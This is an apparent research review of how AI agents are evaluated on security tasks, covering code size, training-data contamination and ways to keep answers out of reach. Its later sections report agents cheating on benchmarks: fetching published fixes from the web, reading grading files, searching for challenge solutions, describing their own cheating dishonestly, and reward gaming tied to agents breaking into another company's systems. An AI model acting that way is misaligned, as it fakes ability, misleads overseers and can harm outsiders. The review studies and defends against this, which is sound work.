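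Input length is an imperfect measure of difficulty because the stored inputs come from a fuzzer. The fuzzer's random changes can leave many bytes in a file that have nothing to do with the crash, so an agent may be able to trigger the same flaw with a much shorter file. The tasks with long inputs also involve different programs and flaws from those with short inputs, so the comparison can't show that length itself caused the failures.

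### The same flaw with more code around it

A cleaner way to test the effect of size is to keep the flaw the same and vary how much other code the model has to read. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes such a test of OpenAI's o3. The test used a flaw Heelan had already found by hand in ksmbd, the part of the Linux kernel that shares files over a network. The flaw was a use-after-free, in which a program releases a piece of memory and later uses it again, so an attacker may be able to put something else there in between.

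Heelan first gave o3 about 3,300 lines of code, made up of the code that handles one type of request, the functions it calls, and the code that sets up and closes a connection. He asked the model 100 times to look for use-after-free flaws. It found the flaw in 8 runs and reported that the code had no flaw in 66. He then gave it the code for all types of request, about 12,000 lines, and it found the same flaw in 1 run out of 100.

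If the extra code had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 1 would happen between 3% and 4% of the time. This is reasonable evidence that more code made the flaw harder to find, although it comes from one flaw and one model. The result probably overstates the problem for an agent, because Heelan used no tools and o3 had to take in all 12,000 lines at once, whereas an agent can search the code and read it in pieces. However, the smaller test benefited from Heelan already knowing the flaw, and therefore how far to follow the function calls.

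In some of the other runs of the larger test, o3 reported a similar flaw that Heelan had not known about, in the code that logs users off. The smaller test could not have revealed this flaw, a zero-day that later received the catalogue number in his title. A grader that accepted only the original flaw would have marked that report as a failure. More code makes any one flaw harder to find but gives the model more flaws to discover, so a test that looks for a single known flaw can understate what an agent would find in a large program.

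### What a model can do with a single function

At the other extreme, a test can give the model only the faulty function. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with restricted access, and reported that it had found and exploited a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system without human help. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reports that he gave just the function containing the flaw to eight small or inexpensive models. All eight found the flaw, including one that uses only 3.6 billion parameters at a time. According to the essay *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, sceptics widely cited this result as evidence that Anthropic had overstated what Mythos could do.

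The result doesn't support that conclusion very well. The prompt told the models that the function handled network data and that a certain length value came from the incoming packet. The function copied the data without properly checking this length, so the prompt pointed almost directly at the flaw. Mythos first had to find the function in an entire operating system. Fort acknowledges that his results are an upper limit on how well these models would do in a search of the full code.

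He counters that a good harness would do the searching and pass individual functions to the model. AISLE, the company he co-founded, takes this approach, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. AISLE's *Your Security Shouldn't Depend on Someone Else's API* also claims that a model with 4.7 billion parameters can find the same flaw "given the right harness". That may be true, but the claim is about the model and harness together, and a harness that picks out the right function has already done much of the work of finding the flaw.

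A harness that gives the model one function at a time would also give it many functions without flaws. Chase Brower, a reader, tried the corrected version of the FreeBSD function on one of the small models, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both versions. They found the flaw in the original every time, but they also reported one in 12 of the 18 runs on the corrected version. Only one model was right in all six of its runs.

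This weakens the original result considerably, because a model that reports a flaw in almost any suspicious function would also pass a test on a single faulty function. The false-alarm rate on ordinary code would probably be lower, since most functions look less suspicious than one that recently had a serious flaw. But even a 1% rate would produce 1,000 false reports in a program with 100,000 functions, and someone would have to check each one.

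Fort also tested the models on a flaw in OpenBSD, a related operating system. An attacker can trigger it only with a carefully chosen number that makes two contradictory comparisons both true. The models again had only the relevant code, and some prompts included hints. Just one of the eight worked out the whole chain of reasoning, so a task with very little code can still be hard.

### Why lines of code are only a rough guide

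Heelan's test also shows that the size of a whole program can be a misleading measure of a task's difficulty. The Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines, but he calculated that someone would need to read only about 3,300 of them to understand the flaw, from the arrival of a network packet to the misuse of memory. This count is a better measure of difficulty than the kernel's size, but it is much harder to obtain because somebody has to understand the flaw first.

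In SRE-Bench, programs of nearly the same length gave very different results. The network protocols and the games both average about 20,000 lines. In the internal tests, GPT-5.6 Sol fully succeeded in 91–100% of its attempts on the protocols, depending on the programming language, but only 2–25% on the games. For Mythos 5.1, the figures were 97–100% and 0–16%.

One likely reason is state, the information a program keeps about what has happened so far. Some of the games' hidden behaviours depend on values from several parts of the program, such as combat, crafting and quests, and the agent has to work out how these parts affect each other. The games also contain decoys that resemble the hidden behaviours but are part of ordinary play. The protocols have state and decoys too, but with them the agent starts with recordings of real traffic.

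The programming language can also matter more than length. SRE-Bench's four games behave identically but are written in different languages, and the C and Rust versions are almost equally long. GPT-6 Astra fully solved the C version in 91% of attempts and the Rust version in 36%. Spence and colleagues note that decompilers, the tools that turn a binary back into something like source code, usually produce output that resembles C. Rust and Go also add more supporting code to the binary.

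Programs in Rust or Go aren't always harder. The Go version of the network protocol has 29,346 lines and the C version has 17,513, yet Sol solved the Go version in every attempt and the C version in 95% of attempts. These comparisons show that a longer program isn't always harder, but each version is a single program, so they can't establish a general rule about languages.

The input format also makes tasks difficult, and in *SWE-Test*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to measure this separately from the difficulty of finding a path through the code. They used 60 tasks from 16 real C and C++ programs. Each task names a condition at a particular line, and the agent has to write an input that makes the program take a path it would not otherwise take. A fuzzer had already found such an input for every task, so all of them are solvable. The grader records whether the agent's input at least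 reached the right function.

Seven models, using the same harness and given feedback on how close they were, solved 36% of the tasks on average. In 25% of attempts the input never reached the function, and in 39% it reached the function but didn't meet the condition. Models therefore failed more often at getting the details of the input right than at reaching the function. Reaching the function is the step one would expect to become harder as programs grow.

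Results varied a lot between programs. In PHP, a complete programming language, the agents succeeded in 60% of attempts and failed to reach the function in only 17%. In a parser of database queries, which has a much narrower job, they succeeded in 6% and failed to reach the function in 82%. Shi and colleagues suggest that the structure of the input and the way the test feeds it to the program affect how easily agents can reach their target. Program size would probably matter more if the agents had to search the code for a flaw, but every task gave them the exact line.

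## How much does having seen the code in training raise a score?

An agent may do well on a program because its model saw the code in training. The public text and code that models learn from can include a test's programs, their flaws and the solutions. Researchers call this contamination. It makes scores harder to interpret, because an agent that remembers an answer may not be able to work one out. Most of the measurements on security tasks described below show a small effect or none, but some could easily have missed a large one.

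### What a model may have seen

In training, a model may have seen only the program's name and purpose, or it may also have seen the source code, a report of the flaw, the fix, or a full write-up with a working attack. How much each helps depends on the task.

In reverse engineering, recognising the program is a big advantage. The agent has to recover information in the source code, so a model that remembers the source already has much of the answer. If it recognises a compiled copy of gzip, it can concentrate on whatever differs from the public version, which may be one reason SRE-Bench's gzip variant was so cheap to solve.

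An agent that searches open-source code for a flaw can read the source anyway. Having seen the code in training may save time, but it doesn't reveal the flaw. The flawed and corrected versions usually differ by only a few lines, so a model would need to have memorized that particular flaw to gain much. Memorizing the flaw would help less on CyberGym's main task, where the agent is already given a description of it. Memorizing the input that causes the crash would help far more, but a model is unlikely to have learned these inputs byte for byte, because they came from a fuzzer, many are binary files, and some are larger than a megabyte.

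Some of this exposure is realistic, because models have seen the source of most popular open-source software and an attacker who uses them benefits from that too. But if a model has also learned about the flaw itself, the score is misleading as a measure of how well an agent finds zero-days, though much less so as a measure of how well it attacks systems whose owners haven't installed a published fix.

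### Flaws from before and after the training cutoff

A model's training data ends at a cutoff date. If having seen flaws in training raises its score, it should do better on flaws disclosed before that date than on later ones. Wang and colleagues made this comparison on CyberGym for four models, each with more than 50 flaws disclosed after its cutoff. The last column below shows the difference in score, calculated from their counts. It is positive when the model scored higher on the older flaws.

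| Model | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 9.7% (133 of 1,365) | 5.6% (8 of 142) | 4.1 (0.0 to 8.2) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11.9% (169 of 1,419) | 12.5% (11 of 88) | −0.6 (−7.7 to 6.5) |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.7% (108 of 1,394) | 8.0% (9 of 113) | −0.2 (−5.4 to 5.0) |
| o4-mini | 2.4% (33 of 1,365) | 2.8% (4 of 142) | −0.4 (−3.2 to 2.4) |

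Only GPT-4.1 did noticeably better on the older flaws. The standard error of a difference between two independent scores combines the standard errors of both:

SE = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For GPT-4.1 the standard error is 2.1 percentage points, so the interval extends 4.1 points to either side of the 4.1-point difference. The second term under the root is nearly six times as large as the first, and the precision therefore depends almost entirely on the 142 newer flaws. The agent solved only eight of those, so the formula is rough. Newcombe's method, which is better suited to small counts, gives an interval from −1.2 to 7.3 points.

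Wang and colleagues report p-values of 0.11 and 0.13 for GPT-4.1 from two statistical tests. If the model were equally good at both groups of flaws, a gap at least this large would appear in roughly one comparison out of eight or nine. That is too often to rule out chance, so the difference isn't statistically significant. But the data are also compatible with a gap of 7 points, which would be most of GPT-4.1's score on the older flaws. Even if exposure had doubled the model's success rate from 4.9% to 9.7%, a comparison of this size would produce a significant result only about half the time.

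Chance is still a reasonable explanation. If exposure had no effect on any model, at least one of four independent comparisons would have a p-value of 0.11 or lower about 37% of the time. The results for the other three models don't rule out an effect either. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet includes a benefit of 6.5 points, which is more than half its score.

The older and newer flaws may also differ in difficulty. OSS-Fuzz has tested some of these projects for years, so the flaws it still finds may be unusually hard to reach, or they may be easy ones in recently added code. The two groups also differ in source, since the older flaws came through ARVO and nearly all of GPT-4.1's 142 newer flaws are probably among the 139 that the team gathered itself. The comparison for o4-mini uses groups of the same size and shows no gap. This is some evidence against a difference in difficulty, but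 o4-mini solved only four of the newer flaws.

Memory should help more when the agent gets no description, because remembering the flaw would then save most of the work. In that setting, GPT-4.1 reproduced 3.5% of all the flaws and 3.5% of the newer ones (5 of 142). Five successes are too few to settle the question, but if memory had a strong effect, the rate should have been lower for the newer flaws.

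Wang and colleagues also argue that the low scores count against contamination. The scores do show that the models hadn't memorised solutions to most of the tasks, but not how the agents solved the few they did. The argument also would not apply to an agent with a high score.

Comparing scores on flaws disclosed before and after a model's training cutoff measures only the effect of knowing the flaw and its fix. The models had probably seen earlier versions of many of the same projects, so familiarity with the code would raise scores on both groups. The comparison also becomes harder with each new model. CyberGym's newest flaws date from April 2025, so it has none that are new to a model trained on later data. *CODE-AUGUR* (Luo, Zafar and colleagues, 2026) limited one test set to flaws disclosed between February and April 2026, but only 24 of the 45 from that period had a public crashing input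 that worked reliably. A score of 50% on 24 tasks has a margin of error of 20 points.

### Rewriting a program without changing what it does

Testers can avoid the problem of dates by rewriting a program so that it looks different but behaves the same. A model that relies on memory of the original should do worse on the new version, while one that analyses the code should do about as well.

*RUSTMIZAN* (2026) applies this idea to 42 known flaws in packages written in Rust. Each flaw comes in several versions, from the whole package down to the faulty function with only the code it needs, and most also have patched copies, which makes 173 programs in total. The agent has to say whether a program is vulnerable and which lines are at fault. The score for the lines is F1, which combines precision P, the share of the reported lines that are really faulty, with recall R, the share of the faulty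 lines that the agent reported:

F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

On the original code, four models from 2026 had F1 scores between 17.5% and 23.2%. The team then changed the layout, rewrote loops in equivalent forms, renamed functions and variables, and inserted harmless comments and code. These changes lowered the average score by only 0.5 points, and a different set of Rust-specific changes lowered it by 0.7 points. The paper concludes that the overall scores show no evidence of contamination.

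That average combines changes in opposite directions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 3.5 points, Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 2.4 and GPT 5.4 lost 1.1, while Qwen 3.6 Plus gained 5.0. With 42 flaws, differences of this size could all be due to chance.

Two details of the rewriting make the result harder to interpret. The team inserted comments and code around the faulty lines and changed names within ten lines of them. An agent that noticed these changes could have used them to locate the flaw, which would hide any drop in score from no longer recognizing the code. The team also removed all the original comments, partly because comments in some patched versions identified the flaw that had been fixed. Losing useful comments could lower a score even if the model had never seen the program.

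To check that their method can detect memorisation, the team trained three small open models on the original programs with the answers. The models' F1 scores for faulty lines rose by 47–72 points, in one case from 6.3% to 78.7%. Rewriting the code then lowered the scores by 44–77 points. The method clearly detects memorised line numbers, which become wrong when someone inserts code above them.

The comparison between original and rewritten programs is much less sensitive to memory of which function contains the flaw than to memory of line numbers. After this training, Qwen3-4B scored 71.6% at naming the faulty functions in the original programs and 67.4% in the rewritten ones, compared with 13.2% without the training. A model that has read public reports about a flaw is more likely to remember the function than a list of line numbers. The small average change for the 2026 models is therefore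 good evidence that they hadn't memorised this test's answers, but weak evidence that they knew nothing about the flaws.

Gemini 3.1 Pro had memorised at least one flaw. While analysing a package called smallvec, it named CVE-2018-20991, the affected version and a suspected line, although the prompt contained no such information. The team found this case in a small subset of the transcripts, so it doesn't show how often models have memorised flaws. Searching transcripts can also miss cases, because a model can use memorised information without mentioning it.

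### Families of rewritten puzzles

CTF challenges are at greater risk of contamination than most real flaws, since players often publish full solutions after a contest. In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) turned each of 16 Python challenges into a family of 24 versions that can all be solved with the same attack. They tested 13 model configurations, with five runs on every version.

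Adding only one kind of useless code had little effect. The agents solved 95.1% of versions with extra conditions, 94.3% with extra functions and 88.5% with extra loops. Renaming everything as well lowered these scores by another 4–7 points. Combining all the kinds of useless code lowered the score to 64.0%, or 55.7% with renaming. The agents solved between 23% and 29% of versions processed with PyObfuscator, a tool that encrypts the text in a program and compresses the code.

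The large drops may have nothing to do with memorization, since even an agent that has never seen the challenge must undo the compression and encryption before it can read the code. Honarvar and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the more sophisticated use of tools that these versions require. Renaming is a cleaner test of memorization because it leaves the program's structure alone. It lowered scores by only a few points, and part of that drop must come from losing names that helped to explain the code.

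Memory could also make little difference on these challenges, because the team chose ones that models could already solve reliably. Only two of the 18 suitable Cybench challenges qualified. One of the other chosen challenges only requires the agent to run a program, and another requires it to disable a command that makes the program exit early. An agent doesn't need to remember the solution to tasks like these. A remembered solution could make much more difference on the harder Cybench challenges, which the team excluded.

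### Asking for the answer without the code

A test that takes less work is to give the model only a task's name and ask for the answer. A model that does better than chance must have learned something about the benchmark, unless the name reveals the answer.

In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) tested whether models had memorised the answers to the OWASP Benchmark, a public collection of 2,740 small Java programs, 1,415 of which contain a planted flaw. They gave three models identifiers such as "BenchmarkTest00171" and asked whether each program was vulnerable. Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 51.6% of cases, GPT-5 in 51.0% and DeepSeek Chat in 49.8%. Answering "vulnerable" every time on the full collection would also score 51.6%, so these results show no sign that the models had memorised which identifiers belong to vulnerable programs.

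This result rules out only the ability to recall an answer from an arbitrary number, which is a poor cue. A model without that ability may still recognise the program when it sees the code. Xiong and Zhang also searched 15,636 transcripts for phrases such as "I've seen this before" and found no claims of earlier exposure. This adds little evidence because, as with RustMizan, a transcript search could miss cases.

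Their third check used 50 warnings from a code-scanning tool about five C and C++ projects, in versions from 10 to 12 months after Claude Sonnet 4's training cutoff. The agent had to separate false alarms from real problems, and it was right about 48 of the 50. This shows that it could do the task without having seen the answers. The result doesn't measure how much exposure had raised the scores on the older Java programs, because the two tests also differed in language and kinds of warning.

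Names can also make a model look contaminated when it isn't. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) notes that file names in the Juliet Test Suite, which has more than 80,000 small test programs, begin with phrases like "CWE89_SQL_Injection". Any model could tell the type of flaw from the name, even if it had never seen the code. The paper describes similar patterns in the OWASP Benchmark, but the near-chance results suggest that the identifiers there don't reveal whether a program is vulnerable.

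### When exposure makes a large difference

Some studies of other programming tasks found much larger effects than the average changes for the 2026 models in RustMizan. RustMizan cites earlier studies in which rewriting the code lowered code completion accuracy by 25% on average and reduced the number of correct repairs by up to 49%. Korda and Evron cite an analysis of software engineering tests in which models passed up to 4.9 times as often on leaked examples as on others. Some of these gaps may reflect difficulty, since rewritten code can be harder to read and leaked examples may be easier.

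How much having seen the code raises a score most likely depends on how closely the required answer matches something in the training data. In code completion, the answer may be the next lines of a public file, and in repair it may be a fix that the developers published. The three small models in RustMizan had trained on the exact programs and answers for ten rounds. An agent that has to produce an input that crashes a program usually has no such text to repeat, even if its model has memorized the flaw.

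By this reasoning, contamination is a bigger risk for tests that ask agents to patch known flaws than for CyberGym's main task. The risk is also bigger for tests that only ask where a flaw is, because one remembered sentence from a public report can be enough to answer correctly. Memory of a flaw can't explain the 22 zero-days that GPT-5 found in current software, since nobody had reported them. The search may still have been easier because GPT-5 had seen the projects in training, and that advantage would be smaller in private code.

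## What keeps answers out of the agent's reach, and what does each protection cost?

An agent can get the answer to a task without working it out. Its model may have seen the answer in training, or the agent may find it during the test, on the web or in a file that the testers left within reach. The score alone doesn't show which happened, if either did. *PatchBench* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of the tasks in SEC-bench, where agents repair known flaws in C and C++ projects, and suggests that the agent may have repeated patches its model had memorised. The agent may instead have looked up the fixes during the test. Le, Shi and Xing (2026), in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*, found that SEC-bench supplies projects with their full version history, where an agent can find the fix, and doesn't block internet access.

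To keep a task out of training data, testers have to control what gets published and when. They also have to control what the agent can read during a run so that it doesn't find the answer.

### Programs that outsiders have never seen

Clean-room programs protect best against memorized answers, because a model can't have seen their code, reports of their flaws, or solutions. SRE-Bench is the most thorough example, and its team had to keep much more than the source code secret.

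Spence and colleagues wrote each program from a private design specification that they will never release. No two programs share source code, and none derives from a public project. The team also changed the fixed numbers in otherwise standard encryption methods, because those numbers would reveal which method a program uses. To protect the programs against analysis, they wrote 44 mechanisms, more than half of which have no public implementation to their knowledge, since a model familiar with a public protection tool may also be able to undo it. By contrast, 39 of the 48 programs in CREBench are slightly modified open-source projects. Such small changes probably offer little protection, judging by how little effort the gzip variant took to solve.

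A paper about a secret test can also reveal its answers, because later models will probably train on the paper. Spence and colleagues therefore left out the exact constants, the conditions that trigger hidden behaviours, and the solutions. Where they would have named an important algorithm, they named one of similar difficulty instead. To check the remaining text, they blanked out the details of each program and asked an agent with a small model to recover them from the binaries. It succeeded within 200 requests, so the paper should save a future agent little work.

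Some tasks also change from run to run. The network server creates a new key for every session, the imitation malware derives its file names and keys from a new secret, and the microcontroller also gets a new secret, so a record of one successful run would not be enough to pass the next. The games are more exposed because the grader replays submitted moves the same way each time, so a leaked winning series would presumably keep working.

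Secrecy doesn't help if the program reveals the answer. During development, the team had agents look for ways to score points without doing the analysis. In an early build, the binary still contained the internal name of a hidden behaviour as readable text. An agent searched the binary for text, found the name and used it to locate the trigger. The team removed the name and added a check that stops the build if a similar one remains. Another audit showed that an agent could try to clean up the malware by deleting everything, so the grader now plants harmless data that the cleanup has to preserve. These audits are valuable, but they miss any shortcut that the auditing agents can't find.

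The team doesn't release the finished programs, so outsiders cannot inspect the tasks. Researchers can ask the team to test their model or agent and report the scores. Every program has a private solution that earns full marks, which is good evidence that the tasks are solvable, but nobody outside the team can look for a lenient grader like the one in CVE-Bench. Outside checks would be especially useful here because the team includes employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models lead the ranking.

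Secrecy also cannot fully protect the programs when the model being tested is hosted. The model has to receive parts of a program to analyse it, so the company that runs the model receives them as well. The programs stay out of training data only if that company also excludes its records of the tests.

Clean-room programs also take a lot of labour. The 5,000 hours covered the 19 programs, their graders and the protection suite, and each program took more than ten times as long as even the slower CVE-Bench applications. If the work grew in proportion to length, one clean-room program as long as a typical CyberGym project would take around 6,000 hours, or three years of full-time work for one person. That estimate is very rough, but the amount of work explains why nobody has built a large collection of such programs.

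### Cheaper protections

Testers can also use real flaws disclosed after a model's training cutoff. This protection ends when a model with a later cutoff is released, and few such flaws are available at any time. CODE-AUGUR, for example, had 24 usable tasks.

New tasks may also be easier or harder than old ones, which makes scores difficult to compare over time. *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks et al., 2026) proposes keeping one fixed set of tasks for comparisons and adding a second that testers keep renewing. It compares this to a consumer price index, whose basket of goods changes with what people buy. To show the danger of not renewing tests, it cites intrusion detection datasets from the early 1990s, which researchers used for more than a decade although the data had become obsolete within two years.

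Testers can plant a new flaw in a known project instead of waiting for one to be disclosed. This gives them a program of realistic size without spending years writing it, and no public report describes the flaw. But a model that has memorized the original code may detect the changed lines, and an agent with internet access could download the original and compare the two. The protection also weakens once the tasks are public, because later models may train on them.

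Mutating code takes even less work. aiXamine's *Vulnerability Patching*, a test in which models repair single functions, periodically renames variables and rephrases its prompts, so a model tested later may get a different version. This makes it harder for a model to repeat memorised text, but does much less to stop it from using its memory of the flaw itself, as RustMizan showed with specially trained models.

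With a held-out set, testers publish some tasks and keep the others private, as CWE-bench's makers do. Outsiders can inspect the public tasks, and a model that does much better on them than on the private ones has probably seen the public tasks before. But a small private set makes this comparison imprecise. If a benchmark has 200 public tasks and 50 private ones, and an agent solves about half of each group, the margin of error on the difference is 15.5 percentage points, so the comparison would reveal only a large effect. A bigger private set would make it more precise but leave fewer tasks for outsiders to inspect.

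Canary strings take almost no work to add. Benchmark makers put a unique random string in every file, and developers who find that string while collecting training data can leave the file out. Abdelnabi and colleagues describe how testers can also check whether a model can reproduce the string. If it can, the benchmark was almost certainly in its training data, but a model that can't may still have seen the tasks, because the string disappears when someone copies a solution into a blog post. A canary also can't keep a real flaw that is already public out of training data, since the project's repository and the security advisories don't contain the string.

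| Protection | What the model may still know | How long it lasts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-room program | General techniques and similar programs | While the program stays private | Over 260 hours per program in SRE-Bench, and no outside inspection |
| Flaw newer than the training cutoff | The project and its older code | Until a model with a later cutoff arrives | Few tasks and constant renewal |
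| New flaw in known code | The project and the original version of the changed lines | Until the tasks enter training data | The flaw may not resemble natural ones |
| Mutated code | The flaw and roughly where it is | Until the new version enters training data, though testers can generate another | Changes can alter the difficulty or mark the flaw |
| Held-out set | Anything public about the programs or flaws | While the set stays private | Wide margins of error and limited inspection |
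| Canary string | Copies and write-ups without the string | While developers filter for it | Very little work, but it depends on developers' cooperation |

### Answers within reach during the run

None of these methods prevents an agent from finding the answer while it works. Le and colleagues studied this problem with 112 real bugs from 84 open-source projects. Each task gives an agent a project with a known bug to patch. The researchers describe three cases in which Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, found an answer instead of working it out.

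The first involved a Go package called xz, where a function could read input without limit. The testers had left Claude Code's web tools on, which is the default. The agent's first four actions were web requests, and the fourth fetched the developers' fix. The agent then wrote a patch, which passed every test, and cited the page in its final message.

In the second case, the agent had to repair bluemonday, a package that removes dangerous code from web pages. According to the bug report, an older problem had returned. The agent searched the version history for that problem's number and found an earlier fix with exactly the change it needed. Its patch followed that fix almost line for line. Le and colleagues had deliberately left the history in place to see what would happen.

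The third leak came from the harness. An earlier version kept the build instructions in the same directory as the grading files, and the agent was told to consult that directory as needed. For a bug in PHP, the agent opened a configuration file that gave the location of the correct patch, and its changes to the code were identical to the developers'. In a run over all the bugs, this kind of permission error affected about 5% of cases, enough to reverse the order of two agents with similar scores.

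Closing one of these routes can leave another open. If testers turn off the web tools, an agent with a command line can still use it to download the fix, so they also have to restrict the network. Le and colleagues surveyed 13 collections used to evaluate patching and found none that enforced such a restriction. Six kept the full version history, including the commits made after the bug. Their own harness deletes the history, leaving only the version with the bug, and keeps the grading files where the agent can't read them.

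### When is looking something up cheating?

Le and colleagues don't blame the agent for searching bluemonday's history, because a developer with the same report would have searched it too. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute, says an agent cheats if it goes beyond the task's scope or breaks the task's rules in order to take a shortcut. That definition works well for judging an agent's conduct, but it doesn't establish whether a score is valid, since an agent can follow all the rules of a badly designed test and still copy the answer.

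Validity is better judged by what a person doing the real job would have had. A developer who repairs a newly reported flaw has the project's earlier history, its documentation and the rest of the web, but no finished fix. By that standard, the web lookup in xz spoiled the test, because the agent read a fix that developers wrote after the report. The configuration file would have spoiled any test. But in the bluemonday case, the earlier fix already existed when the old problem returned. Finding it shows a useful skill, although it is weak evidence that the agent could have repaired a bug with no precedent.

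Looking up a published fix can be legitimate in a different task. Someone who has to apply the fix to an old version of a program is supposed to find it, and an attacker who targets systems without the latest updates would look it up too.

Deleting the whole history removes information that the agent ought to have. Keeping the earlier commits and deleting the later ones would be more realistic, but it takes care because later commits can survive in version tags and other leftover records. SWE-bench, a widely used test of repairing ordinary software bugs, prunes those tags and records for its Python tasks and removes the link to the public repository.

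The web is harder to restore to an earlier date. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, left internet access on in its SWE-bench runs so that agents could install the packages they needed, but this also let them download newer versions of the code that already contained the fix. Testers can install packages in advance and cut the connection, but then the agent has only the tools the testers thought to include. In CyberGym's image task, the agent had to install a missing tool. Without internet access, it might have failed for a reason unrelated to its ability.

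### VEX-Bench and answers that nobody has published

Some security tasks need web access. *VEX-BENCH* (Shi, Tsien and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can tell if a known flaw in a library affects a project that uses it. Scanners raise many false alarms here, because a project may include a flawed library without ever running the flawed part. The agent gets the project and a CVE number, and has to research the flaw itself.

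Each run takes place in an isolated container without the answers or the project's version history. The agent can't tamper with tests, because the grader only compares the agent's conclusion with a label. The agent can search the web, and the main protection is that the answers were not online. Five annotators with experience in software engineering and security judged the 75 cases themselves rather than taking answers from existing reports.

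This protection took little work. Each case took about half an hour to label, and all five people labelled the first 15 cases, so the first round took roughly 70 hours. However, the answers are less certain than ones confirmed by a crash. On those 15 cases, the annotators' agreement was 0.667, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Reviewers later questioned about 12% of the labels in the remaining cases.

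Shi and colleagues describe the environment as sealed, "with no path to the answer", which is too strong for a test with web access. They took the cases from public proposals to change a project's code, where developers may have discussed whether a flaw affected them. The team looked for leaks from these pages and found no meaningful evidence. Publication created a bigger problem, because the paper links to the benchmark's code and data. If these include the labels, an agent tested today can look them up.

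### How often agents go looking for the answer

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026), from the security company Dreadnode, measured how often agents cheat when they can. The team gave 22 models the same 23 Cybench challenges with web search on. When the instructions didn't mention cheating, 78 of the 210 passes (37.1%) involved an attempt to find a published solution or read the answer from the test's own files. At least one such attempt was made by 21 of the 22 models.

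Earlier estimates for Cybench were much lower. CAISI found that agents had succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of its logs. Part of the difference comes from how the two groups count. CAISI's figure is a share of all runs, and on that basis the 78 passes would be 15.4%. Kouremetis and colleagues also count a pass as cheated if the agent searched for the challenge by name, even if the search didn't turn up the answer. Agents probably also cheated more in their study because they had web search tools and no rule against using them to find solutions.

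Every model in AISI's study tried to cheat in some runs of its security tests, even though each task has rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rate for GPT-5.4 at 14.1%. Agents also have opportunities to cheat well beyond security tests. Kouremetis and colleagues cite BenchJack, an audit of ten prominent agent benchmarks, which found that most could give near-perfect scores to an agent that hadn't solved any tasks.

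A plain instruction to solve the challenge legitimately cut the share of runs with an attempt to cheat from 33.0% to 18.6%, and a stricter warning that listed forbidden actions lowered it to 8.5%. Either instruction takes almost no resources to add, but instructions alone don't prevent all false passes. Even with the stricter warning, eight models still had passes that involved cheating, and more of the remaining attempts targeted the test's own files rather than the web.

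The study also shows how hard it is to correct a score afterwards. Without a rule against cheating, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 of the 23 challenges (83%). It attempted to cheat on 15, including 11 of those it passed. Counting those 11 passes as failures lowers its score to 35%, but excluding all 15 runs raises it to 100%, because the model solved the other eight. With the plain instruction, it passed 20 challenges (87%) without cheating on any of them.

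Kouremetis and colleagues say that cheating inflated Opus 4.8's first score 2.4 times, from 35% to 83%. However, 83% was a far better estimate of what the model could do, since it could evidently solve many of the challenges it had looked up. The same applies to a lesser extent to the whole group of models. Without a rule, the average pass rate was 41.5%, and passes without cheating accounted for 26.1 points of that. With the plain instruction, the cheating-free rate rose to 36.0%, which suggests that cheating had inflated the average by about 6 points, rather than the 15 that the team attributes to it. Each model had only one attempt per challenge under each instruction, so the results for single models are imprecise. Cybench's solutions have also been public for years, so some of the cheating-free passes may depend on memory.

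When agents may have looked up the answers, removing the suspicious runs is easier than blocking access to the answers and running the test again. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* removed 400 of its 6,480 patch attempts because a model had looked for the existing fix. However, the remaining runs are a fair sample only if agents look for answers equally often on easy and hard tasks. That is unlikely, which is a reason to run the test again instead.

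### Finding the runs that went wrong

Testers need to read transcripts to know whether an agent found the answer, which is slow when runs are long. CAISI warns that reading every transcript by hand can take too long, while checking only a few can miss rare cases. If 0.3% of runs contain cheating, someone who reads 100 at random has a 74% chance of seeing none of it. Language models can read far more transcripts, but they make mistakes. Kouremetis and colleagues used one that often missed evidence in transcripts of more than 100 messages, so they added an automatic search for suspicious commands and had a person settle the disagreements.

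AISI reviews transcripts by hand for all its published evaluations and says the extra work delays results. Asking the agent is not a good substitute, because when AISI questioned models about their attempts, the models described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

Canaries can also help during a run. Abdelnabi and colleagues suggest hiding random values in places an honest agent has no reason to read, such as the directory with the grading files. If one of the values appears in the agent's output, the agent has read something it shouldn't have, and testers can discard the score without reading the whole transcript. The method takes very little effort, but it can't detect a solution that the agent found on somebody else's website.

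Isolation also protects people outside the test. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into another company's systems, and *CheatBench* (2026) reports that reward gaming, or pursuing a high score by unintended means, contributed to the incident. Abdelnabi and colleagues argue that the test environment has to be more secure than the program under attack, because otherwise breaking the test is easier than breaking the program. They suggest paying for an agent to attack the environment first and treating it as secure if the agent hasn't succeeded after spending, for example, $10,000. The result would hold only for agents of about the same ability, so testers would have to repeat the test attack for stronger models.

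## Are planted vulnerabilities a fair substitute for natural ones?

When testers plant flaws in a real program, the answers haven't been published, and the testers can count the flaws an agent missed because they know how many they planted. In *LAVA*, Dolan-Gavitt, Hulin and colleagues (2016) presented a tool that plants flaws automatically. They built it mainly because researchers need programs with known flaws to measure how often a bug finder misses a flaw or raises a false alarm.

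People who plant vulnerabilities can choose the type of flaw, whereas a natural collection contains only what people happened to find and report. Automated planting can also produce new tests on demand. *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016) proposed a service that would supply programs with newly planted vulnerabilities and grade the results.

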